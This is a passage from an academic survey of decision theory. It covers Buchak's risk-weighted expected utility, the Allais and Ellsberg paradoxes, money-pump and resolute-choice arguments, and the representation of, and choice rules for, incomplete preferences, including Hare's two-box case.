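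The two drinkers differ when they choose between a coin toss for one cup or two and an 82% chance of two cups, with nothing otherwise. The coin toss is worth about 1.21 to the sated drinker and 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 to the cautious one. The 82% chance is worth about 1.16 and 1.34, respectively. So the sated drinker takes the coin toss, while the cautious drinker risks getting nothing because the second cup is worth much more to them than to the sated drinker. By Buchak's representation theorem, preferences that obey her axioms determine a single risk function, a single probability function, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of scale.

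### The Allais choices with a risk function

The table uses Buchak's example, in which r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| L₁: 10% chance of $5M | 0.2 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |
| L₂: 11% chance of $1M | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| L₃: 10% chance of $5M, 89% chance of $1M | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
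| L₄: $1M for sure | 1 | 1 |

The agent prefers L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃, as many people do, even though its outcomes are only amounts of money. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would prefer L₃ to L₄.

Buchak's axioms replace independence with weaker conditions. The agent's preference between two options must stay the same when their shared outcomes change, but only if the events come in the same order from worst to best under all four options, the original two and the changed two. Economists call such options comonotonic. The Allais lotteries are not comonotonic, because in L₂ ticket 1 pays a million and tickets 12–100 pay nothing, while in L₃ the reverse is true. The weaker conditions therefore don't require the agent's preferences in the two pairs to match.

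Some philosophers think this gives up too much. Bottomley and Williamson, in *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), defend an axiom called betweenness, under which an agent that is indifferent between two options should be just as happy to let a random device pick one. The cautious drinker violates it. One cup for sure and a 71% chance of two cups are both worth 1 to them, but a coin toss between these options is worth only 0.85. Bottomley and Williamson also object that neither expected utility nor Buchak's theory lets an agent's attitude to risk depend on the stakes. Buchak's risk function gives a 50% chance the same weight whether the prize is coffee or a cure.

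A risk function can explain caution about small gambles without Rabin's absurd result. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². An even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 is then worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50, so the agent refuses it. But it will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 if the prize is more than $3,000. These calculations assume that the agent faces no other risks. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to non-expected utility theories in general, so Rabin's theorem is not a decisive argument for the new theory.

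### Paying to remove a choice

Suppose the agent learns the result of the Allais draw in two stages. It first learns whether its ticket is numbered 1–11, which has a probability of 11%. If it isn't, the agent gets a million. If it is, the agent can choose between a million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of five million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

Before the draw, planning to take the million amounts to L₄, which is worth 1, and planning to gamble amounts to L₃, which is worth 0.9901. The agent therefore wants to take the million. But if one of tickets 1–11 comes up, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 and the million is still worth 1, so the agent will gamble.

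An agent that foresees this knows that keeping the choice is worth only 0.9901 to it, so it would give up as much as 0.0099 in utility beforehand to have the choice removed and be sure of the million. But it could have secured the million without giving up anything, by keeping the choice and taking the million whenever the choice arose, so the sacrifice leaves it worse off whichever ticket comes up. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects to risk-weighted theory because its agents can adopt a strategy that does worse in every state than another available one.

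This decision has the form of the independence money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The pump works on any agent that prefers A to B but prefers pB + (1 − p)C to pA + (1 − p)C. Here A is the gamble, B and C are both a million for sure, and p is 0.11. Someone who makes the Allais choices might still prefer the million to the gamble after the first stage. This version would not work on them, but one in which tickets 12–100 pay nothing would. They would plan to gamble, because they prefer L₁ to L₂, but take the million if they still had a choice after the first stage.

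Gustafsson also describes a pump that works on anyone with the Allais preferences, however they rank the gamble and the million. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent L₂ on heads and L₃ on tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to swap L₂ for L₁ or L₃ for L₄, and the agent will pay a small price for either swap. But a coin toss between L₂ and L₃ gives the same overall probabilities as one between L₁ and L₄: 45% for nothing, 50% for one million and 5% for five million. The swaps therefore cost the agent money without improving its prospects. If the exploiter offers to leave before the toss for half the price of a swap, an agent that predicts its later choices will accept the offer.

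This argument assumes stochastic dominance, which Buchak accepts, and that each choice should depend only on what lies ahead. The full independence axiom also rules out preferring A to B but being indifferent between them when both are mixed with C. To establish this part of the axiom, Gustafsson must also assume completeness and transitivity, so his argument for the full axiom does not directly apply to agents with preferential gaps.

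Peter Hammond's consequentialist argument reaches a similar conclusion without money. Suppose an agent's choice should depend only on the outcomes it can still bring about. Once one of tickets 1–11 has come up, the agent should choose between the gamble and the million without considering what the other tickets would have paid. Suppose also that choosing a plan in advance should lead to the same result as choosing when the time comes, because the same outcomes are available either way. The agent's preference between L₃ and L₄ must then match its preference between the gamble and the million. The same reasoning applies to L₁ and L₂, so the preferences in the two pairs must match, as independence requires. A defender of the Allais choices must therefore reject one of Hammond's assumptions.

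### Refusing free information

The same example shows why a risk-weighted agent may refuse information that costs nothing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximizer never does better, on average, by choosing before it looks at free evidence. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e. Good's result is that

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e)

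On the left, the agent learns e and then picks the best act, while on the right it picks one act for all cases. The left side cannot be smaller because the agent could always ignore the evidence. The theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that learning doesn't change the outcomes.

The right side is the value of choosing now, because the expected utility of an act is the average of its expected utilities after each possible piece of evidence. Risk-weighted values do not average in this way. After the first stage of the draw, L₃ is either a gamble worth 1.65 or a million worth 1. Their probability-weighted average is about 1.07, but before the draw L₃ is worth 0.9901.

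Suppose the agent can choose between L₃ and L₄ now, or first learn for free whether one of tickets 1–11 has come up. If it chooses now, it takes L₄, worth 1. If it learns first, it will gamble when the answer is yes, so learning first amounts to choosing L₃. The agent would therefore pay up to 0.0099 to choose without the information. The information is harmful because the agent can't rely on itself to carry out its present plan after learning it. A resolute agent would carry out its plan, so the information wouldn't harm it.

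### Resolute agents and whole plans

A naive agent plans to take the million but gambles if it gets the chance, so it ends up with L₃. A sophisticated agent pays to have the choice removed. A resolute agent keeps to the plan and gets the million without paying.

Defenders of sophisticated choice can point out that expected utility maximizers also pay to restrict their later choices when, like Ulysses, they expect their desires to change. But the agent in the Allais draw keeps the same utilities and risk function throughout. It disagrees with its later self only because the draw has ruled out some tickets, so its fee is harder to justify than theirs.

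Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resoluteness and rejects them all. In one version, which he finds in Buchak's book and elsewhere, the agent follows its plan even though it now prefers to deviate. He considers this irrational. In another, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. This avoids exploitation but suggests that something was wrong with the original preferences. An agent might also make itself unable to deviate, but this adds an option that the original problem did not contain.

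The most appealing remaining defence is that past risks can matter. The economist Mark Machina supported it with the case of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and then wants to abide by the result, as in the coin toss for the kidney. Gustafsson replies that she wants to abide by it because fairness is part of the outcome. A cautious agent could similarly include regret in its outcomes, and might then keep to its plan without acting against its preferences. But then expected utility theory can explain the Allais choices without a risk function. Richard Pettigrew has argued more generally that expected utility theory can capture the preferences of risk-weighted agents, a claim that Buchak rejects.

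An agent that evaluates whole plans and carries them out faces a different difficulty. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that for such an agent, risk-weighted theory recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility theory. Suppose the agent values every dollar equally, has r(p) = p², and can take bets with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. One bet is worth −$25, so the agent refuses it. Two together are worth −$12.50, but three are worth about $9, so the agent accepts three as a package. A hundred are worth about $4,150, not far below their average winnings of $5,000. As a plan includes more gambles, their results offset each other more and the risk function matters less.

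Buchak could avoid this result by letting agents evaluate choices one at a time, or group them however they like. But the agent would then refuse each of the three bets when considering them separately and accept all three when considering them together. Thoma objects that the theory would no longer capture a steady disposition to choose under risk, because the agent's caution would depend on how it grouped its choices. She thinks other alternatives to expected utility theory face the same challenge.

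### When the guaranteed million is not certain

A risk-weighted agent also has to decide how finely to describe its outcomes. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 5/9. If we combine the two worse outcomes into one, that outcome is an even chance of 0 or 1, worth 1/4. The gamble then has a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, so it is worth only 4/9. In expected utility theory, combining outcomes never changes a gamble's value if each combined outcome gets its average utility.

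Buchak therefore requires final outcomes, which specify everything the agent cares about. But a million dollars is not a final outcome, because the winner may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit, or have an unexpectedly happy marriage. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve centred on its usual utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They regard this as generous to Buchak, since it implies that the agent is more than 99.9999% certain that life without the million will be worse than the life it would normally expect with the million.

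On these assumptions, L₃ is worth about 0.900 and L₄ about 0.887, so the agent no longer prefers the guaranteed million. It still prefers L₁, worth about −0.073, to L₂, worth about −0.079. Its choices now match those of an expected utility maximizer. Thoma and Weisberg tried making the agent more cautious by raising the exponent in r(p) = p² in steps of 0.01 up to 10. The agent eventually preferred L₄ to L₃, but by then it also preferred L₂ to L₁. Their results strongly suggest that no exponent produces both Allais preferences.

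The preferences return if life is more predictable. With a standard deviation of 0.1, any exponent from 2.05 to almost 2.9 produces them, but at 0.19 only a narrow range between 2.5 and 2.6 does. Thoma and Weisberg consider even r(p) = p² extreme, since an agent with this risk function who values every dollar equally would refuse a bet with even chances of losing $100 and winning $299. They argue that a common attitude should not depend on such a specific risk function.

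Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, give a reason to doubt that a risk function adds much, even as a description of behaviour. They draw on an experiment in which people divided a budget among three assets, each with a known one-third chance of paying off. For the vast majority, alternatives to expected utility that respect stochastic dominance could fit the choices at most slightly better. The experiment did not offer a near-certain million, and it can't settle what is rational, but it suggests that the Allais choices are a poor guide to how people handle ordinary known risks.

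Other risks also affect the answer to Rabin. The agent that refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 had a fixed amount of money. If its wealth is instead equally likely to be anything between zero and $100,000, and the bet is independent of its wealth, accepting adds about $4.89 to the value of its position. To make it refuse, we would have to curve its utility function, and that curvature is what led to Rabin's problem.

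One possible reply is that agents may decide for themselves where to stop describing outcomes. Edward McClennen defended this view, arguing that any evaluation of risk has to stop somewhere. It seems reasonable for an agent with a narrow task, such as a treasurer responsible only for a fund's year-end balance. It is less convincing for someone who cares about their whole life, because two descriptions of the same gamble can then lead to different choices. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) gives two answers to the Allais objection, and *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) lists technical and philosophical problems with both.

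Detailed outcomes also make the theory hard to use. An expected utility maximizer choosing between L₃ and L₄ can ignore tickets 12–100 and any other possibility that both options share. A risk-weighted agent generally cannot, because even a risk unaffected by its choice can change how its possible outcomes rank. Briggs argues that such an agent loses a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak denies that this makes the agent irrational, but accepts that it is a drawback of her theory. The drawback is greatest for an agent with little time or computation, which may have to estimate its prospects in health and marriage before deciding about a lottery ticket.

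## Agents who cannot compare every pair of options

We can tell a preferential gap from indifference by making one option slightly better or worse and checking whether the agent now has a preference. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, gives the example of someone who has no preference between bowling and a picnic, then learns that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more than before. They would rather pay the old fare. If they had been indifferent, they would now prefer bowling, so if they still have no preference, they have a preferential gap.

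An agent may have no preference between two options, A and B, even after one of them is slightly improved, say by an extra dollar. If A⁺ and B⁺ are the improved versions, the agent prefers A⁺ to A and B⁺ to B, but has no preference between A⁺ and B, or between A and B⁺. Hare, in *Take the sugar*, describes this attitude as insensitive to mild sweetening.

If we called this attitude indifference, we would keep completeness but lose transitivity, since the agent would be indifferent between A and B and between B and A⁺ while preferring A⁺ to A. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, therefore define indifference more strictly. An agent is indifferent between two options only if it prefers exactly the same alternatives to each of them. A single small improvement that fails to settle the choice is enough to show that the agent cannot compare the options, although no finite number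 of tests can prove that it is indifferent.

Bales and his co-authors give two reasons to think that a rational agent can have gaps in its preferences. First, the gaps in examples like the picnic don't look like mistakes. Second, completeness requires coherent preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes, but an agent can perform only finitely many computations in its lifetime, so rationality can't demand completeness if it can't demand the impossible. A defender of the standard theory can reply that completeness is an ideal, and that the argument about computation doesn't show that an agent with unlimited time would still have gaps.

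### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose someone has no preference between a career in the army and one in the priesthood, and a slightly higher army salary doesn't change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four explanations, drawn from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

The person may not know their own ranking. This needs no new theory, because they can assign probabilities to their possible rankings and maximize expected utility. If they think it equally likely that the army is better for them by 2 units and worse by 2 units, the expected difference is zero, and a raise worth 0.1 should make them join the army. So if ignorance were the whole explanation, a rational agent would respond to the raise. It would also have a reason to pay for advice about what it really wants. (The calculation does assume that the agent can measure the two differences on a common scale.)

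A second possibility is that the comparison is vague. There may be no fact about whether the army is better, worse or equally good, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Or the careers may be incomparable, so that no comparison holds.

Chang herself holds that some options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She considers all the reasonable answers to how much better A is than B. If every answer is positive, A is better, and if every answer is negative, B is better. If the only answer is zero, they are equally good, and if there are no answers, they are incomparable. In all other cases they are on a par. Suppose the reasonable answers to how much better a career in the army is than one in the priesthood run from −2 to 3. An army pay raise worth 0.1 shifts the range to between −1.9 and 3.1,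 so the careers are still on a par. A raise worth 5 shifts it to between 3 and 8, so the army is better.

It is therefore worth sweetening an option further when the first small improvement fails to settle the choice. If a large enough improvement settles it, we can describe the gap with a range of utilities, whether we attribute the gap to vagueness or parity. If no improvement does, numbers may be the wrong way to describe it. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a more general model that covers both cases. It replaces the range with a set of permissible rankings, some of which may themselves be incomplete.

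### Replacing one utility function with a set

The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that an agent that cannot compare every pair of options can still have a weaker kind of utility function. If the agent prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent between them, their expected utilities are equal. But A can also have the higher expected utility when the agent cannot compare the two, so we cannot tell from the function which pairs the agent is unable to compare.

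A set of functions solves this problem. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

A ≽ B if and only if EU_u(A) ≥ EU_u(B) for every u in U

Completeness would guarantee that every lottery is at least as good as itself, so without completeness this has to be a separate assumption. The agent strictly prefers A to B if every utility function gives A at least as high an expected utility as B and at least one gives A a higher one. If some functions favour A and others favour B, the agent cannot compare the two.

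Two utility functions, u and v, might represent the preferences of the traveller who ranks Paris above Rome and Rome above a remote village. Both give Paris 1 and the village 0, but u gives Rome 0.6 and v gives it 0.8. The traveller prefers Rome to a 50% chance of Paris (with the village otherwise), and prefers a 90% chance of Paris to Rome. If the chance of Paris is between 60% and 80%, the traveller has no preference between that gamble and Rome. An even chance of Rome or the village has an expected utility of 0.3 on u and 0.4 on v, so the traveller prefers a 45% chance of Paris to it, but has no preference between it and a 35% chance of Paris.

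This traveller violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of continuity, because no probability of getting Paris makes them indifferent to Rome. The 2004 theorem uses a version that does not require such a probability to exist. Under this version, if A is at least as good as every lottery in a sequence that approaches B, then A must be at least as good as B. The same holds when A is the option that varies, or when both do. Agents that also rank some goods infinitely above others violate even this version and need a different representation.

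Strict preferences are more sensitive to small changes. The traveller prefers an 80% chance of Paris to Rome, because it is better on u and equal on v, but cannot compare the two if the chance falls to 79.9%. Karni and Vierø point out that we cannot mend this by also requiring strict preferences to survive any small enough change to either option, because David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that the two continuity requirements together imply completeness. They avoid the problem by starting from strict preference and defining weak preference in terms of it. A set of functions can then represent strict preference, with one option preferred to another exactly when every function ranks it strictly higher. Small enough changes to the options do not alter that ranking.

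The set U is not unique. Adding the average of u and v, which gives Rome 0.7, leaves the traveller's preferences the same, because any lottery that is at least as good as another on both u and v is also at least as good on their average. Once we fix the utilities of Paris and the village, the preferences do determine the largest set that represents them. Here that set contains every function that gives Rome a utility from 0.6 to 0.8.

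This also suggests a way to build the set of utility functions. Nau (2006) shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can start from a list of preferences and derive the rest from the axioms. The traveller needs to say only that Rome is at least as good as a 60% chance of Paris and no better than an 80% chance. Each statement is a linear constraint on the utility functions, and the set contains every function that satisfies them all. To check whether A must be at least as good as B, we find the function in the set that gives A the lowest expected utility relative to B. If A's expected utility is still at least as high as B's, the preference follows. With finitely many outcomes and statements, this is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve easily.

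### Sets of probabilities

An agent can also have gaps in its preferences because its evidence is poor. In an example from Adam Elga, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see what number should describe your confidence that the next item will be toothpaste. In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley developed a theory for agents with a single utility function and a set of probability functions. Such an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility on every probability function in the set.

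Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn is the standard test for such theories. It holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". This violates the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay if the ball is yellow. The table gives the value of each bet, with a utility of 1 for winning $100 and 0 for winning nothing.

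| The bet wins if the ball is | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

On Bewley's theory, the agent cannot compare the two options in either pair. The theory therefore permits the common choices, but it also permits the opposite ones, so it doesn't explain why most people choose as they do. We can explain the common choices by assuming that people compare the options' lowest expected utilities, which are higher for red in one pair and for "black or yellow" in the other. A less pessimistic agent could use a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected utilities. It would still have the common preferences as long as it gave the lowest more than half the weight.

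The rule of comparing lowest values restores completeness, because it ranks every pair of acts, but it violates independence. Under this rule, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, it wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. So it is indifferent between the two bets but prefers the coin toss to either. An agent with Bewley's preferences cannot compare the two bets, but it satisfies independence.

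Karni and Vierø measure an agent's incompleteness of belief about an event by the range of known chances of winning that the agent can't rank against a bet on the event for the same prizes. For black, this range is 0 to 2/3. They measure incompleteness of taste by the range of guaranteed amounts that the agent can't rank against a lottery with known probabilities.

In an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, people chose between a bet and a series of lotteries with known chances, or let a coin decide. About half the participants chose the coin repeatedly but at least once refused to pay to keep it, which is consistent with incomplete preferences. People may also randomize because they are indifferent or want to hedge. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) introduces a mechanism to separate these motives, and finds that even flexible models of complete preferences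 often could not account for choices that violated expected utility. Some real choices seem to reflect gaps in people's preferences, although these findings can't tell us whether the gaps are rational.

### When beliefs and values are both imprecise

In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich considers a graduate who is thinking of entering medical school. She has no precise probability of succeeding and no precise utility for life as a physician. Weirich assumes that the graduate reasons ideally and that reflection takes her no time or effort, but thinks her attitudes may still be imprecise because reflection cannot make up for missing information or experience.

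Which options an agent can compare may depend on whether we represent her with a single set of probability–utility pairs or with separate sets of probabilities and utilities. Suppose failing medical school has a utility of 0 and the graduate's current job has a utility of 0.5. In one pair, her chance of success is 0.9 and life as a physician has a utility of 0.6, so medical school has an expected utility of 0.54. In the other pair, the numbers are 0.7 and 0.8, and the expected utility is 0.56. Both exceed 0.5, so she prefers medical school. But if we use separate sets and allow every combination, we must also consider a chance of 0.7 with a utility of 0.6. That combination gives medical school an expected utility of only 0.42, so she can no longer compare the two options. Nau finds that people often use separate sets because they assess probabilities and utilities independently, but that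 this method lacks a convincing basis in axioms.

A technical problem with sets of pairs is that the average of two pairs need not be a pair. Suppose the traveller is unsure about the weather as well as about Rome. In one pair, rain has a probability of 0.2 and Rome has a utility of 0.4. In the other, both numbers are 0.8. If we average the expected utilities from the two pairs, rain has a probability of 0.5, but Rome has a utility of 0.72 in rain and 0.48 in dry weather. The utility of Rome now depends on the weather, although it did not in either pair.

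As with u and v, adding this average would not change any preference, so the preferences alone can't exclude it. Nau proves that without completeness, the usual axioms for unknown probabilities allow the agent's representation to include such functions. The standard axiom that preferences between prizes do not depend on the state ensures only that at least one genuine pair agrees with the preferences. To represent the agent by pairs alone, Nau has to strengthen that axiom.

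### Which options the agent may choose

A set of functions can represent an agent's preferences, but an agent whose preferences have gaps must still choose. It could use any of three rules to determine which options it may take. Under *maximality*, which Aumann suggested, it may take any option unless it prefers some particular alternative. Under *E-admissibility*, a term from Isaac Levi, it may take an option only if that option has the highest expected utility on at least one function. Under *interval dominance*, it may take any option unless that option's highest expected utility on any function is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative.

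The rules give different answers for the five options in this table.

| Option | Value on u | Value on v | E-admissible | Maximal | Allowed by interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A minus a little | 0.9 | −0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | No | No | No |

Interval dominance is too permissive. It allows the agent to choose "A minus a little", although A is available and better on both functions. It also compares a value on u with a value on v, which is meaningless unless the functions are on a common scale. The rule may be useful when an agent knows only the range of each option's value and not which function produces which value.

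The other two rules disagree about B. No single alternative is better than B on both functions, so B is maximal. But A is better on u and C is better on v, so B is not the best option on either function. If the agent can toss a coin between A and C, it has a good reason to exclude B, because the toss is worth 0.5 on each function, which is more than B is worth on either.

If B were worth 0.6 on both functions, it would beat the coin toss. B would still not be E-admissible, because A is worth 1 on u and C is worth 1 on v. But if we add the average of u and v to the set, B becomes E-admissible, because it is worth 0.6 on the average while A and C are each worth 0.5. Adding the average doesn't change the agent's preferences. So whether an option is E-admissible can depend on which functions we use to represent the same preferences.

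We can fix this by using the largest set that represents the preferences, which includes all such averages. The two rules then nearly coincide for an agent that can randomize. If an option is not E-admissible on this set, some lottery over the alternatives is better on every function. In the original example, B is not the best option on any average, because at least one of A and C is always worth 0.5 or more.

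Hare's prospectism applies E-admissibility to every coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. Weirich applies much the same idea to probabilities and utilities together, so that an option is rational if it maximizes expected utility on some admissible pair. According to Bales and his co-authors, Weirich traces the idea to I. J. Good. In the version of the medical school example with separate sets, the graduate may either enter medical school or keep her job.

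Some people find this too permissive, partly because an agent that may choose either way can trade A⁺ for B and then B for A. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) proposes a vote among the possible completions of the agent's preferences. If the agent knows only that it prefers A⁺ to A, there are three strict rankings of A⁺, A and B, and A⁺ comes first in two of them, so the agent should choose A⁺ over B. But this result depends on including A. If the options are instead A, B and a slightly worse version of B, then B comes first in two of the three rankings. An option can therefore win because the agent thought of a worse version of it, which seems a poor reason to choose it.

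### A dollar in one of two boxes

Hare's best-known case tests whether agents with gaps in their preferences should judge an option by its overall chances of yielding each outcome or by comparing outcomes state by state. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two opaque boxes gets A and which gets B, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The agent sees the dollar go in but doesn't know which box holds which prize.

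| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A⁺ | B⁺ |
| Take the left box | B | A |

Must the agent take the right box? Every utility function that fits its preferences supports doing so. On any such function, the right box is better by

½[u(A⁺) − u(A)] + ½[u(B⁺) − u(B)]

which is always positive. So the agent prefers the right box, and neither maximality nor E-admissibility allows the left one.

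Hare also compares this with a simpler choice. A coin toss puts either A or B into a single box, and the agent can take the box with or without an extra dollar. Refusing the dollar would obviously be irrational. The agent has the same chances of the same outcomes as before, with an even chance of A⁺ or B⁺ if it takes the dollar and an even chance of A or B if it doesn't. If only these chances matter, it must take the right-hand box in the original case too.

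There is also a tempting argument that the agent may take the left box. If A is in the right box, the choice is between A⁺ and B, and if B is in the right box, the choice is between B⁺ and A. The agent has no preference in either case, so it knows that it would have no preference if it could look inside. Acting on the attitude it would have with full information does not seem irrational. Hare develops this argument into a second theory, deferentialism, which lets the agent evaluate outcomes with a different utility function in each state.

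Bales, Cohen and Handfield accept the state-by-state argument. They propose Competitiveness, the principle that an agent may choose an option if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes meet this condition, so the agent may take either. In the one-box case, refusing the dollar gives a worse outcome in both states, and they think this explains why refusing it is irrational. They object that prospectism treats the two cases alike.

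They also argue against the idea that the dollar counts in favour of the right box and nothing counts in favour of the left. In their example, a charity tosses a coin to decide which box gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, then adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity also puts a suit in each box. The recipient would much prefer a suit with casual clothes to any other outcome, so they should take the left box. Counting the items separately wrongly favours the right box, because both boxes offer the same chance of a suit and of each voucher, and only the right one has a dollar. But the example doesn't affect the argument from utility functions, because those functions apply to whole outcomes and can give a high value to a suit together with casual clothes.

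Their other objection concerns unequal chances. Suppose a die roll determines the contents of the boxes, and the right box has a 1/6 chance of containing A and a 5/6 chance of containing B. In the one-box case, the agent should take the dollar whatever the odds. But in the two-box case, prospectism now permits either box, because A is much better than B on some completions and the left box is more likely to contain A. Bales and colleagues find this mismatch suspicious. It seems reasonable, though, because only the left box now offers a high chance of A.

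### Why the agent should take the dollar

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject the appeal to full information. Suppose one gamble gives an agent A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. The agent knows it won't be indifferent between the gambles after the toss, because one of them will have produced the better outcome. Before the toss, it should still be indifferent. So an agent can't always adopt an attitude just because it knows it would have that attitude with full information. Anyone who thinks this inference works for a lack of preference, but not for a lack of indifference, needs to explain the difference.

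A stronger principle related to Competitiveness also leads to a preference cycle. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first is better in some state and not worse in any. The three gambles below depend on which of three equally likely tickets is drawn.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A⁺ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A⁺ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A⁺ |

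G₁ is better than G₂ on ticket 1, and the agent has a gap on the other two, so it must prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, it must prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. Competitiveness itself only permits choices, so it doesn't force the agent into this cycle. But Bales and colleagues are also drawn to a stronger version, which requires an agent to choose a competitive option when only some options are competitive. Under that version, an agent that chooses between these gambles two at a time will make cyclic choices.

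Francis and Gustafsson also use three assumptions to argue directly for taking the dollar: transitivity, the sure-thing principle, and the claim that only chances matter when the agent can compare all the outcomes. We can see how such an argument works by adding an outcome C that is clearly worse than both A and B, and again using three equally likely tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
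|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C |
| Exchange A and C | C | B | A |
| Exchange B and C | B | C | A |
| Exchange A and C | B | A | C |

Each step swaps two outcomes that the agent can compare between equally likely tickets and leaves the remaining ticket unchanged. The agent should therefore be indifferent at each step and, by transitivity, between the top and bottom rows. Ticket 3 pays C in both rows, so by the sure-thing principle the agent should also be indifferent between getting A on ticket 1 with B on ticket 2 and getting B on ticket 1 with A on ticket 2. By the same reasoning, the agent should be indifferent between the two boxes without the dollar, even though it cannot compare their prizes in either state. Adding the dollar makes the right box better.

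Someone who wants to permit the left box must reject one of these assumptions. That is hard to justify, especially because the appeal to full information fails in simpler cases, so an agent with gaps in their preferences should take the dollar.

### A lottery that is better than an option although none of its outcomes is

A multi-utility agent can also, surprisingly, prefer a coin toss between A and C to B while preferring neither A nor C to B, as in the table of choice rules. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives the example of a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer has no preference between keeping what they own and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what they own and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades gains one apple and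 one orange on average, so any utility function that values both fruits linearly ranks it above not trading.

Lederman thinks that the consumer should not prefer the coin toss, since they will take home only one of its outcomes and prefer neither to what they have. This follows from Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The principle is almost trivial when preferences are complete, but Lederman proves that, given some natural constraints on the gaps, it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. He gives up independence and constructs a consistent theory that keeps a weaker version of it.

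Negative Dominance doesn't permit the agent to leave the dollar. It restricts preferences only when no outcome of one lottery is better than any outcome of the other, and in Hare's case the agent prefers A⁺ to A. Lederman's theory therefore respects stochastic dominance. A stronger principle from Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti violates stochastic dominance, because it requires a gap between two lotteries whenever their outcomes can be paired so that there is a gap in each pair.

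Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. They describe a choice between a job that pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the fixed package. But that person may not prefer the fixed package to either of the other two if it were guaranteed. Francis and Gustafsson think such a person cares about salary and vacation, and has no reason to also care whether one complete package ranks above another.

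Negative Dominance also causes trouble when lotteries affect several people. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either A⁺ each or B⁺ each, while another decides which of them gets A and which gets B. Each person has a better prospect under the first toss, with an even chance of A⁺ or B⁺ rather than of A or B. But however the coins land, the first toss gives one person a better version of the prize they would have had under the second, and gives the other a different prize that we can't rank against theirs. If the combined outcomes are therefore incomparable too, Negative Dominance implies that the first toss is not better, although it is better for each person. Someone who finds it obvious both that Negative Dominance is true and that whatever is better for everyone is better overall could conclude that the prizes were comparable after all.

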